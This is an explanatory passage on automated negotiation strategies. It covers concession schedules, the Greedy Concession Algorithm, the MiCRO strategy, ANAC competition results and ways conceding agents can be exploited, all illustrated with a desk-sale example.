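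A party can use the same numbers to decide when to accept. If the buyer's offers were random and equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80, the seller should accept $60 or more with one further offer to come, and $65 or more with two.

The asking prices for the desk never fall below $60, and the expected gains are too high. The table compares the gain the model predicts with what the same prices would earn from one buyer with a fixed limit.

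| Offers | First and last price | Gain the model predicts | Gain from a buyer with a fixed limit | Gain with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $65, $60 | $15.63 | $11.88 | $13.33 |
| 3 | $67.81, $60 | $19.34 | $12.73 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $74.44, $60 | $29.66 | $14.11 | $18.18 |

The predicted gain of $29.66 with ten offers is impossible, because the buyer's limit is on average only $20 above the seller's. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their bidder overestimates its gain, and that the error grows with the number of rounds. Their schedule would be right for a seller who meets a new buyer in each round, because the seller then learns nothing about the next buyer's limit from one buyer's refusal. A seller who faces the same buyer throughout should use even spacing.

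Even so, the schedule earned significantly more than every other bidding strategy in their simulations, at every number of rounds. The simulations used a pie-splitting problem with between 1 and 100 rounds, and the opponents used the acceptance rules of several existing agents, including the top three from the 2012 ANAC competition, a Boulware agent and a conceder. The schedule's lead was especially clear with only one round, because many of its rivals still demanded a great deal and got nothing. With many rounds, it behaved like an extreme Boulware agent. These results do not show that the model's assumption about refusals is right, because many time-based agents accept worse offers as the deadline approaches, which benefits a bidder who holds out.

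### Choosing among many possible deals

When a negotiation covers several issues, the refusal of one offer often reveals little about whether the next will be accepted. In *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues therefore give every possible deal its own acceptance probability and treat these probabilities as independent. They also reduce the agent's payoff by an amount that depends on how many offers it plans to make. A deadline is a special case in which there is no reduction up to a certain number of offers, and no further offers are possible after that.

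An example from Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, shows how such planning works. Bo wants to have dinner with Ace and can propose three kinds of restaurant:

| Proposal | Bo's utility | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 |

If Bo has time for only one proposal, it should be fast food. With time for two, Bo should add sushi and propose it first, for an expected utility of 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.396. Proposing fast food first would reduce this to 0.288. The order matters only if Ace would accept both places, because Bo then gets whichever was proposed first. Baarslag and colleagues use the same argument to prove that an agent should make its chosen offers in descending order of its own utility, whatever the acceptance probabilities are. They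 call this the Concession Lemma.

Choosing the offers is harder than ordering them, because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of deals. The Greedy Concession Algorithm starts with the single best offer. It repeatedly adds whichever offer would raise the expected payoff most, and stops when the cost of another offer exceeds the benefit. Finally, it sorts the list by the agent's own utility. The algorithm provably produces the best possible sequence if each additional offer costs at least as much as the one before. The agent repeats the calculation in each round if the other side's replies have changed its estimates.

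For a single price whose acceptance probability falls evenly, the algorithm selects 1/2 first and then 5/8, closely matching the formula in the earlier paper. Each further offer adds less. By the formula, the second raises the expected gain by about 14 per cent of the range and the tenth by about 2 per cent. If every planned offer cost the desk's seller $2, the algorithm would plan five. Against a single buyer with a fixed limit, the seller should plan only two evenly spaced prices, because a third would add $1.67, less than the $2 it costs.

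The researchers also applied the algorithm to a negotiation between a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle builder, with 180 possible contracts covering price, delivery, payment and other terms. They assumed that the chance of a contract being accepted equals its utility to the other side. Under that assumption, the algorithm selects the Nash solution first, provided that failure is worth zero to both sides. If both sides prefer one contract to another, the algorithm selects the preferred one first. Its ninth choice was worth 0.58 to the parts maker and 0.78 to the builder, although that contract ranked only 47th by the parts maker's own utility. A purely selfish agent can therefore make offers that are good for both sides, because the other side is more likely to accept them.

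In simulations with 5 to 25 rounds, the algorithm outperformed three former ANAC winners and an agent that conceded at a steady rate overall. With 15 rounds and 1,600 possible deals, it earned 0.95 on average, compared with 0.89 for the best of the others. With only 27 deals, it earned 0.88, the same as its closest rival, because an agent can try a large share of so few deals without careful planning. Its advantage was also greater when the deadline was early.

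These tests favoured the algorithm because the simulated opponent accepted deals at random with exactly the probabilities that the algorithm was given. Baarslag and colleagues say that its win was therefore to be expected. The results show how much an agent could gain from accurate probabilities, but a real agent would first have to estimate them.

### A better fallback

The Greedy Concession Algorithm assumes that failure is worth nothing. Suppose Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2. If Bo can make only one proposal, fast food has an expected utility of 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29 and sushi has 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so Bo should propose sushi. The freezer meal adds more to the riskier proposal because Bo is more likely to need it. With two proposals, Bo should suggest sushi and then Italian.

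Florijn and colleagues adapt the algorithm to such cases by treating the fallback as a special offer that comes last. They prove that the resulting sequence is the best for a fixed number of rounds if the agent's acceptance probabilities do not change during the talks. Mohammad had already extended a faster version of the algorithm to negotiations with a fallback in *Optimal time-based strategy for automated negotiation* (2023) but, according to Florijn and colleagues, did not directly prove it optimal in this setting.

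A fallback slows concession in both price models. If another buyer has offered $50 for the desk, the seller should space the prices evenly between $50 and $80. If the seller makes three offers, the best prices are then $72.50, $65 and $57.50 instead of $70, $60 and $50, so each step is $7.50 instead of $10.

In the model where the seller learns nothing from refusals, the last offer with a fallback of *r* is (1 + *r*)/2. The $50 outside offer gains the seller $10, a quarter of the $40 range, so *r* is 1/4 and the last price rises from $60 to $65. The seller would also ask $65 with two offers left and no fallback, because the expected gain from one more round of bargaining is also $10. The outside offer therefore affects every price in the schedule as an extra round would.

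Holding out for more also makes more talks fail. With three evenly spaced prices, the chance of no sale to this buyer rises from 25 per cent to about 44 per cent when the seller has the $50 offer. The seller accepts this risk because it still gets $50 if the talks fail. If the other offer might disappear, the fallback is worth less and the seller should concede sooner. Florijn and colleagues leave such uncertain fallbacks to future work, including the common case in which an agent's fallback is another unfinished negotiation.

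## Is it better to match the opponent's concessions or to predict them?

A seller on a fixed schedule lowers the price at the same rate whether the buyer is raising the offer quickly or not at all. The buyer's offers are evidence of what the buyer will do next, and a program can use that evidence in two opposite ways. With an adaptive strategy, it forecasts how much the buyer will concede and accepts nothing less. With an imitative strategy, it responds in kind to each concession or refusal.

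### Forecasting where the buyer will stop

Suppose the desk's buyer opens at $40, offers $43 after one round and $46 after two, and the talks last ten rounds. If the buyer keeps conceding at this rate, the offer will reach $70 at the deadline. An adaptive seller therefore asks for at least $70 throughout and gains $30. A seller who lowered the price evenly from $80 to $40 would have settled with the same buyer at about $57.

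According to *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (de Jonge, 2022), most of the agents that have done well in ANAC assume that the opponent is following a time-based schedule, estimate the best offer it will ever make, and neither propose nor accept anything worse for themselves. No strategy can earn more against that opponent if the assumption is right, the forecast is accurate and delay carries no penalty.

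Overestimating the buyer's limit costs a seller much more than underestimating it. A seller with a minimum price of $40 who insists on $70 loses $2 if the buyer would have gone to $72, but loses the entire $28 gain if the buyer would have stopped at $68. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $65 to $75. Insisting on $70 earns $15 on average, because half of the sales fail, while asking $65 earns a certain $25. The seller could avoid this problem by accepting the buyer's last offer, but only if the seller can tell which offer is the last.

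Forecasting also works badly when both sides do it. If a stubborn seller keeps repeating $75, an adaptive buyer will conclude that the price won't fall, and pay it. De Jonge points out that the best strategy therefore depends on the strategies other agents use. An adaptive agent does best against time-based agents, but if everyone else adapts, a hard-headed time-based agent does best because the others give in to its demands. A designer can compromise by letting a selling agent adapt only down to a floor of, say, $55, but the best floor depends on the buyer's preferences, which the seller doesn't know.

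### Matching concessions of unknown size

A tit-for-tat seller answers every concession with one of equal size and makes no forecast. This gives a buyer who can adapt a reason to concede more. The seller cannot exploit a buyer who concedes too much, because it concedes as much in return, and a tough buyer cannot exploit the seller much either.

When price is the only issue, concessions are easy to match. If the buyer adds $3, the seller takes off $3. With a second issue, the parties may disagree about whether a concession has happened. Suppose again that a week's wait for collection costs the seller $3 and the buyer $6. The buyer offers $50 with collection today, then tries to be helpful by moving collection to next week at the same price. The buyer has given up $6, but the seller is $3 worse off. A tit-for-tat seller who measures the move by its own gain treats it as a tougher demand and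 holds firm. A tit-for-tat buyer, having received nothing in return, then holds firm too.

The seller can also make the opposite mistake. If the buyer later switches back to collection today, the seller gains $3 and rewards the buyer with a $3 concession, although the switch also gained the buyer $6. A seller who knew the buyer's utilities could correct for both errors. Without that knowledge, a negotiator can infer little about how much the opponent gave up from how much the negotiator gained.

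### Counting offers instead of measuring them

De Jonge's MiCRO strategy, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, avoids the problem by counting the other side's offers. Before the negotiation, the agent ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself. At each turn it compares *m*, the number of different offers it has made, with *n*, the number of different offers it has received.

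1. If *m* ≤ *n*, the agent is ready to go one place further down its list, to deal *m* + 1. If *m* > *n*, it will go no further than deal *m*.
2. It accepts the latest offer if that is at least as good as the lowest deal it is ready for.
3. Otherwise it proposes deal *m* + 1 if it is ready to, and if not, repeats one of its earlier offers at random.

The agent also never proposes or accepts anything worse than no deal.

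Suppose the desk's price can be $50, $60 or $70 and the buyer can collect today or next week. The two parties rank the six deals as follows, with their gains in brackets:

| Place | Seller's list | Buyer's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70, today ($30) | $50, today ($30) |
| 2 | $70, next week ($27) | $50, next week ($24) |
| 3 | $60, today ($20) | $60, today ($20) |
| 4 | $60, next week ($17) | $60, next week ($14) |
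| 5 | $50, today ($10) | $70, today ($10) |
| 6 | $50, next week ($7) | $70, next week ($4) |

If both use MiCRO and the seller starts, they agree on the sixth move:

| Move | Party | *m* | *n* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | 0 | 0 | Proposes $70, today |
| 2 | Buyer | 0 | 1 | Proposes $50, today |
| 3 | Seller | 1 | 1 | Proposes $70, next week |
| 4 | Buyer | 1 | 2 | Proposes $50, next week |
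| 5 | Seller | 2 | 2 | Proposes $60, today |
| 6 | Buyer | 2 | 3 | Accepts $60, today |

The seller's offer in the third move is worse for the buyer than the seller's first offer, but the buyer still answers with a new offer because MiCRO treats any new offer as a possible concession. If the buyer had repeated "$50, today" in the fourth move, the seller would have made two different offers to the buyer's one, and would have repeated old offers until the buyer made a new one.

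The strategy needs only a ranking of the deals. The seller doesn't have to know how much better $70 is than $60, and never estimates anything about the buyer.

MiCRO moves down its list one deal at a time, but two MiCRO agents always agreed within 80 seconds in the largest domain de Jonge tested, which had 390,625 possible deals. They saved time by not updating a model of the opponent, and they may also not have had to go far down their lists. If the two agents' rankings of the deals were unrelated, they would typically reach agreement after about 550 offers each, compared with about 195,000 each if the rankings were exact opposites, as they are when only price matters.

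### When MiCRO is the best reply to itself

Two MiCRO agents agree on the first deal that both are ready to accept. De Jonge calls each party's gain from this deal its balance value, which is $20 for both parties in the example. If several deals become acceptable to both agents at once, each party's balance value is its smallest gain from any of them.

De Jonge proved in 2024 that MiCRO is a best response to itself among "consistent" strategies, under conditions that typically hold in ANAC according to Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*. A consistent party follows three rules:

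- It doesn't propose a deal that is no better for it than one it has refused, unless it has first proposed the refused deal itself.
- It doesn't accept a deal that is worse for it than one it has refused, with the same exception.
- It doesn't refuse a deal that is at least as good for it as one it has already proposed.

In de Jonge's example, a seller asks $100, a buyer offers $75 and the seller then asks $50. The seller should at least have asked for $75 before going lower.

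The desk example shows why the theorem works. Suppose the seller uses MiCRO and the buyer wants something better than $60 with collection today. The buyer prefers only two deals to that one, and they are fifth and sixth on the seller's list. To bring the seller down to its fifth deal, the buyer would have to make four different offers. After offering the two deals it prefers, the buyer must propose either $60 today, which the seller will accept, or something worse for itself. If the buyer has proposed something worse, consistency requires it to accept $60 today when the seller proposes that deal. The buyer therefore cannot gain more than the $20 it gets by using MiCRO. The same argument works whenever the first deal that both lists have in common is unique, provided that the parties have enough time, lose nothing by waiting and prefer that deal to none.

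Ordinary strategies sometimes break the consistency rules. For example, the Boulware seller who would accept $41 just before the deadline would have refused $50 one round earlier. A party can also be inconsistent on purpose. If the marketplace allows any collection date in the next ten years, a buyer can propose $40 with collection in nine years, then in nine years and a day, and so on. MiCRO moves one place down its list after each of these offers. A consistent buyer who had made these offers would have to accept almost any sensible proposal, but one who only wants to bring the price down would keep refusing. De Jonge considers it reasonable to assume that most agents are consistent most of the time.

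The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fair price. When price is the only issue, two MiCRO agents meet in the middle of the list of permitted prices, even if the Nash solution is elsewhere. If the desk's marketplace allows every whole dollar from $20 to $80, the buyer starts at $20 and the seller at $80, and they agree on $50. The seller gains $10 and the buyer $30. No consistent strategy would earn the seller more against a MiCRO buyer, so the seller can do better only by getting the list changed before the talks begin.

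This doesn't happen in a balanced domain, where the balance values are close to the gains at the Nash solution. They equal those gains if the Nash solution has the same place on both parties' lists, as $60 today does above. De Jonge checked the 35 domains that ANAC used in 2012 and 2013, where each agent's utilities run from 0 to 1. Both balance values were within 0.1 of the Nash solution in 29 domains, and within 0.05 in 20. De Jonge sees no obvious reason for this.

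### What the competitions ask agents to do

In ANAC's standard format, two agents make alternating offers over several issues. Each knows its own utility function but not the other's. Every agent negotiates with every other in many domains, and the organisers rank the agents by their average utility. The deadline has usually been three minutes, though it was one minute in 2022. The agents can exchange thousands of offers in that time, so they have far more chances to test each other than human negotiators do.

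The main league, now called the Automated Negotiation League, has changed its task many times. This account of the years up to 2022 comes from Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, who helped to organise the league:

| Year | Main task |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Two agents with "linear" utilities, which simply add up the value of each issue |
| 2013 | The same, but agents could store data between negotiations with anonymous opponents |
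| 2014 | About 10³⁰ possible deals, and utilities that do not simply add up |
| 2015–2018 | Three or more agents; in 2017 and 2018 they could learn from six repeats of the same negotiation |
| 2019–2020 | Two agents that knew only part of the preferences they represented |
| 2021–2022 | Two agents that could learn about named opponents over many negotiations |

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) sets out rules that reward agents for deceiving each other. An agent's score has two parts. The first is its gain over no deal, as a fraction of the largest gain it could have made. The second is its share of one extra point, which the two agents divide according to how accurately each has estimated the other's preferences. The organisers score accuracy from 0 to 1 by comparing each estimated ranking of the deals with the true one. If the two agents' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.2,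 they get 0.8 and 0.2 of the point.

MiCRO would do badly under these rules because it has no opponent model. It would get none of the extra point, which is worth as much as the difference between an agent's best possible deal and no deal. MiCRO also reveals its preferences by making new offers in exactly the order it ranks them. The 2026 agents knew how many rounds they had but could not carry any information from one negotiation to the next.

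ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) reports the results of the season's last leaderboard tournament, which had 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent came first with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The organisers' default agent scored 1,245. The organisers announced the official standings separately, in Bremen on 20 August. Snake broke a naming rule and was not among the 32 agents listed for the official competition.

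ANAC (2026) also ran leagues that year for agents that manage factories in a simulated supply chain and for agents that bargain with people. For 2027, it plans to add a league in which an agent and a person negotiate together against a third party.

### How the successful agents conceded

The 2022 league provides the most detailed evidence on what good entries had in common. Nineteen agents took part, and each pair negotiated 50 times in a row, each time over a new, randomly generated set of about 200 to 10,000 possible deals. The organisers then erased the agents' memories and repeated everything with the preferences swapped. Both sides got zero if they failed to agree. DreamTeam109Agent won with an average utility of 0.7247, just ahead of ChargingBoul with 0.7238.

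Renting later reran the whole competition with more repetitions and a corrected version of one faulty agent. This time ChargingBoul came first with 0.739. The six best agents reached a deal in 81 to 95 per cent of their negotiations, so all of them were willing to lose some deals. AgentFish reached a deal 99.7 per cent of the time but averaged only 0.590, while its opponents averaged 0.911. SmartAgent lost too many deals, agreeing in only 57 per cent of its negotiations, and came last with 0.551.

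Several of the better agents were tough early and adjusted their demands to the opponent's record. DreamTeam109Agent aimed for a high utility first and used the opponent's past speed to estimate how many rounds remained. If it thought the current round was probably the last, it accepted any offer. It also demanded less from opponents with whom earlier negotiations had gone badly. SuperAgent divided each negotiation into time slots and recorded the average value of the offers it received in each. The next time it met the same opponent, it demanded at least that average in the corresponding slot. Near the end, it made friendlier offers at random, so that opponents could not count on them.

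Remembering past opponents helped some agents a great deal. Five of the top six agents did so, including all of the top four. When Renting erased all memory after each negotiation, DreamTeam109Agent fell from third place to 17th. But SmartAgent rose from last to eighth, so its learning had made it worse. MiCRO, which has no memory, fell from 10th to 14th. Renting explains that agents without memory can still benefit when their opponents learn how to reach agreement with them.

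### MiCRO against the former winners

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top agents from four years of the competition, with a three-minute deadline. Every pair negotiated at least three times in each domain. The averages in the table exclude self-play (negotiations between two copies of the same agent).

| Opponents | Domains | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average | MiCRO in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
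| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.663 | 0.66 | 0.790 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.641 | 0.636 | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.753 |

MiCRO's lead is small, and de Jonge counts the 2012 and 2019 results as ties. Its advantage is clearer in self-play. On the 18 domains from 2013, two MiCRO agents scored 0.745 each, compared with 0.708 for two copies of Beta One, its closest rival from 2018.

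The 2018 agents were designed for negotiations among more than two parties, and the 2019 agents for negotiations with incomplete information about their own preferences, so both groups were at some disadvantage. The comparison with the 2012 and 2013 agents is fairer because they were built for this kind of negotiation, and MiCRO still came first or tied for first against them.

According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, MiCRO came ninth of 19 competitors in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023.

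They also extended the strategy to talks among three or more agents. Their version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. If it counted only the most generous opponent's offers, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding while a stubborn third agent waited to benefit. The stricter rule created a deadlock at first, because an agent that was due to concede might accept an old offer instead of making a new one. If the third agent then refused that offer, no agent's count had changed and all three could repeat themselves forever. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by also counting an acceptance of a new offer as a concession.

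They tested this version in ten scenarios from 2015 against the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018, in every possible group of three, including groups with several copies of one agent. MiCRO had the highest average utility:

| Agent | Average utility | Average when it reached a deal | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
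| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. The table also shows that ANAC's winners have conceded in different ways. Atlas3, which won in 2015, almost always reached a deal, while PonPoko, the 2017 winner, failed to reach one in about a tenth of its negotiations but got more from the deals it made.

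### Why average scores and equilibria disagree

In Renting's rerun of the 2022 competition, MiCRO came tenth by average utility, with 0.640, but it was the best agent by another standard. Suppose two people must each choose one of the 19 agents to negotiate for them, and both know how every agent does against every other. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither person could gain by switching agents while the other did not. The table shows part of this game. Each figure is the average utility of the agent on the left against the agent at the top, over 2,500 negotiations.

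| | Against ChargingBoul | Against SuperAgent | Against MiCRO | Against ProcrastinAgent | Tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChargingBoul** | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.490 | 0.739 |
| **SuperAgent** | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.721 |
| **MiCRO** | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.104 | 0.640 |
| **ProcrastinAgent** | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.377 | 0.630 |

If the other person chooses ChargingBoul, the tournament winner, the best reply is MiCRO, which scores 0.822. Two people who both chose ChargingBoul would therefore each have a reason to switch. If the other person chooses MiCRO, none of the 19 agents scores higher than MiCRO itself, at 0.820, so a pair of MiCRO agents is an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium in which each person picks a single agent is a pair of SuperAgents, which score 0.767 each.

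The tournament average gives every opponent equal weight, including ones that few people would choose after seeing the results. MiCRO did very badly against some of these. In its negotiations with ProcrastinAgent, MiCRO averaged only 0.104 and ProcrastinAgent 0.085, so the two must rarely have reached a deal. When an opponent makes few new offers, MiCRO stays near the top of its own list of offers. Overall, MiCRO reached a deal in only 71 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 89 per cent for ChargingBoul, but it earned more when it did, about 0.90 compared with 0.83.

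De Jonge (2022) had described this weakness in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, the note accompanying the entry, writing that MiCRO is hard to exploit but cannot exploit weaker opponents. Predicting the opponent is more profitable when some opponents are weak. Renting suggests that learning agents may lose their advantage over MiCRO when only strong agents remain.

Equilibrium analysis assumes that both people are perfectly rational and know all the results, and a new agent could overturn the equilibrium. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium people will choose. By the figures above, a person deciding between MiCRO and SuperAgent should choose MiCRO only if there is more than about a 34 per cent chance that the other person will too. Otherwise SuperAgent is safer, even though two MiCRO agents would earn more than two SuperAgents.

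The average is just as sensitive to who takes part. Renting used the results of the full tournament to rank the agents in each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more. Every agent, including SmartAgent, came first in some of them. ChargingBoul won about two-thirds of the groups that included it. Renting also considered several other ranking methods and found none convincing. For example, the Elo system from chess assumes that an agent must be stronger than every agent ranked below it, but in negotiation three agents can each beat one of the others in a circle. One of the propositions in Renting's thesis is that no single negotiation strategy is dominant.

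The three-party tests have two equilibria as well. Three MiCRO agents earn 0.837 each, and three PonPoko agents earn 0.746 each. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, MiCRO earns 0.631, the lowest score of the four agents tested. PonPoko concedes less readily, and under the stricter rule one agent that is slow to concede is enough to stall the concessions of both MiCROs.

### Are the test negotiations too easy?

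De Jonge concluded from MiCRO's success that ANAC's linear domains are too simple to test sophisticated agents. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling an essential part of negotiation, but if an agent with no model of its opponent can match the best agents, winning in these domains does not show that the winner's model was any good. De Jonge wants researchers to use harder domains or at least include MiCRO in their comparisons, but does not recommend MiCRO for practical use or for negotiating with people.

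The evidence for this is strongest when all the opponents are good. De Jonge tested MiCRO only against groups of three or four leading agents and against two simple Boulware agents, both of which it beat. MiCRO does best against strong opponents. In the larger and more mixed field of 2022, agents that learned about their opponents earned clearly more on average than MiCRO did, even though the utilities were still linear. These competitions can therefore show that an agent adapts well to a varied group of opponents, but they are less useful for showing that it would do well against other strong agents.

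De Jonge's explanation for MiCRO's success has also held up only partly. If MiCRO did well because the domains were balanced, it should rank lower when they are not. Renting measured balance slightly differently, as the gap between the total utility of the deal two MiCRO agents would reach and the highest total available. The gap was 0.05 or less in 80 per cent of the 2012 and 2013 scenarios, but in only 62 per cent of the random scenarios used in 2022. However, when Renting divided the 2022 scenarios into three groups by balance, all the agents did better in the balanced ones, and their ranking hardly changed from group to group.

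How strongly the parties' interests conflict matters much more:

| Scenarios | Average utility of all agents | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Most balanced third | 0.689 | 84% |
| Least balanced third | 0.611 | 79% |
| Least conflict | 0.814 | 93% |
| Most conflict | 0.471 | 68% |

The degree of conflict also affects which agents win. DreamTeam109Agent came first in the scenarios with the most conflict but only seventh in those with the least.

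## How are conceding agents exploited, and what protects them?

A buyer who knows where a seller's schedule ends has no reason to agree sooner if waiting costs nothing. Suppose the desk's buyer knows that the asking price will reach the seller's $40 limit at the deadline. The buyer can keep offering $40.40 until the seller accepts at the last moment, leaving the buyer with a gain of $39.60 and the seller with 40 cents. De Jonge uses the same split, 0.99 to 0.01, to illustrate the risk for an agent known to fall to its reservation value. Conceding later doesn't protect the seller, because Boulware and conceder schedules with the same target end at the same price.

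The buyer can work out the seller's target from its offers, without seeing its program. If the price goes from $80 to $76 to $72 in the first two of ten rounds, the buyer can extend the line to round ten and get $40. If the schedule is curved, two concessions are still enough to calculate both the speed and the target, provided the seller uses the usual formula and the buyer knows the deadline. A Boulware seller's target is harder to work out, because with γ = 1/5 the price falls by less than two cents in the first two rounds.

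### Stopping above the limit

A seller can protect itself by refusing to go below a target set above its reservation value. If the seller's reservation value is $40 and it stops at $55, a patient buyer pays $55 instead of $40, but the seller loses every buyer whose limit is between $40 and $55.

The best final price depends on how many buyers wait for it. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80, and the seller lowers the price in very small steps. A share *w* of buyers wait for the final price, and the rest buy as soon as the price reaches their limit. Let *f* be the final price's position in the range, so that $40 is 0 and $80 is 1. The seller earns an average of (1 − *f*²)/2 of the range from buyers who don't wait and *f*(1 − *f*) from those who do. Weighting these by 1 − *w* and *w* and finding the maximum gives

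*f* = *w*/(1 + *w*)

| Buyers who wait | Best final price | Average gain | Average gain if the price falls to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $43.64 | $18.18 | $18.00 |
| 25% | $48.00 | $16.00 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $53.33 | $13.33 | $10.00 |
| All | $60.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 |

A few patient buyers hardly change the seller's best plan for lowering the price. If every buyer waits for the last price, nobody buys at the earlier ones, and the seller is in effect naming a single price. The seller then has to hold that price, because buyers who expect another cut will wait for it.

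### What small steps give away

When a negotiation covers several issues, the order of a seller's offers reveals what the seller cares about. Suppose again that delaying collection by a week costs the seller $3 and the buyer $6. The seller proposes $70, $69 and $68 with collection today, and then $70 with collection next week. If these offers run from best to worst for the seller, the buyer can tell that the delay costs the seller at least $2, because the seller offered $68 with collection today before offering $70 with collection next week. The buyer can also tell that it costs no more than $3, because the seller has not yet offered $67 with collection today.

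The buyer also wants the desk today, but can pretend to prefer next week and offer to collect it today for $2 off. The seller accepts, and the buyer gets a discount for doing what both of them wanted. With price steps of $10, the buyer would have learned only that the delay costs the seller no more than $10. A buyer who guessed and asked for $5 off would have been refused.

Mohammad's proposed score for negotiating agents accounts for the risk of revealing preferences by combining an agent's expected gain with how little its opponent learns about them. An agent can hide some of its ranking of deals by proposing those of roughly equal value in random order. However, if it treats deals within $5 of each other as equal, it may concede up to $5 more than necessary. The random order also hides information that an honest opponent could have used to find a better deal for both.

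### Stalling and filler offers

If a buyer repeats an offer of $40 for nine of ten rounds while the seller concedes evenly, the seller's price falls from $80 to $44. Agents gain by stalling, which is why they so often repeat their offers under the alternating-offers protocol.

MiCRO prevents this by never getting more than one new offer ahead of its opponent. It has to be able to go one offer ahead, because if both agents waited for the other to concede first, neither would start.

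But a seller using MiCRO cannot tell a buyer who is stalling from one who has reached their limit. Suppose the marketplace allows every whole dollar from $40 to $80 and the buyer's limit is $55. After 16 offers the buyer reaches $55 and can only repeat it. By then a MiCRO seller who moved first has come down to $64 and starts repeating too. They miss a sale worth $15 to them combined. If both use MiCRO, they agree only when the buyer can pay about $60 or more. Against a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, this seller does about as well as one who names a single final price of $60.

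MiCRO also counts offers regardless of how good they are, so a buyer can bring the price down by proposing collection dates years away. Suppose storage costs the seller $3 a week and the buyer wants the desk today for $45. About 1,500 possible deals are at least as good for the seller as that deal, so an honest buyer would have trouble getting the seller that far down the list. An inconsistent buyer needs only about 1,500 offers that the seller would never accept, and agents in the competitions can exchange that many within the time limit.

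The seller could respond by counting only offers that are better than no sale, but that would also penalise honest buyers. If the list of prices started at $20, an ordinary MiCRO buyer would offer $20 and then $21. The seller would count neither as a concession and would keep repeating $80. The buyer would then stop conceding too, and the talks would stall after three different offers.

### Hidden and phantom letters

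An agent can also lie about what there is to negotiate, as the postal worker who hid a letter did. Endriss (2006), in *Multiagent Systems*, gives an example in which inventing a letter works just as well. Ann and Bob each have one letter for a house 2 miles to the left of the post office and another for a house 1 mile to the right, so each would walk 6 miles alone. If one takes all the letters for the left and the other takes all those for the right, the first walks 4 miles and saves 2, and the second walks 2 miles and saves 4. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the shorter trip and save 3 miles each on average.

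Suppose Bob hides his letter for the house on the right. He now appears to need to walk only 4 miles, so going left would save him nothing. The deal with the highest Nash product sends Ann left and Bob right. Bob delivers the hidden letter on that trip and saves 4 miles for certain, while Ann saves 2.

Bob could get the same result by inventing a letter. If he claims to have one for a house 3 miles beyond the house on the right, whoever goes right would have to walk 8 miles. That is more than Ann's entire round, so she goes left. Bob walks to the first house on the right and turns back.

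Ann could expose the invented letter by asking to see it, but she can't ask to see a letter she doesn't know about. She can't punish Bob by hiding a letter of her own either. If both hide their letters for the right, they declare only the trip to the left. Whoever loses the coin toss walks 6 miles in total and saves nothing, while the other makes only a secret trip to the right and saves 4. Ann therefore saves 2 miles on average, the same as if she had been honest while Bob lied. Against an honest partner, hiding the letter raises her saving from 3 miles to 4. Hiding this letter never lowers either worker's average saving, so only good intentions keep them honest. Choosing the trips by lottery removes the incentive to lie in some kinds of task but not in all.

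### A reputation for stubbornness

Waiting is a good plan only if the other side will eventually give in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargaining in which each party might be obstinate, meaning it always demands the same amount and never accepts less. A rational party can then gain by pretending to be obstinate.

Suppose the buyer and seller each demand $24 of the $40. Either can give in and accept the $16 the other has left. A small concession, such as lowering the demand to $23, would reveal that the party making it is not obstinate. In equilibrium, a party that has revealed this gives in immediately if the other may still be obstinate. So neither concedes gradually, and each only decides when to give in.

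Suppose the deal loses value at a rate *r* of 5 per cent an hour. By waiting another hour instead of giving in, the seller loses about 5 per cent of $16, or 80 cents. If the buyer gives in during that hour, the seller gets $24 instead of $16, which is $8 more. A 10 per cent chance of this exactly makes up for the delay. In general, a party is indifferent between waiting and giving in when its rival gives in at this rate:

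rate = *r* × (gain from giving in) / (own demand − gain from giving in)

Here that rate is 0.05 × 16/8, or 10 per cent an hour. If the buyer gave in at a higher rate, the seller would do better to keep waiting, and if at a lower rate, the seller would do better to give in immediately. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, so each gives in at 10 per cent an hour.

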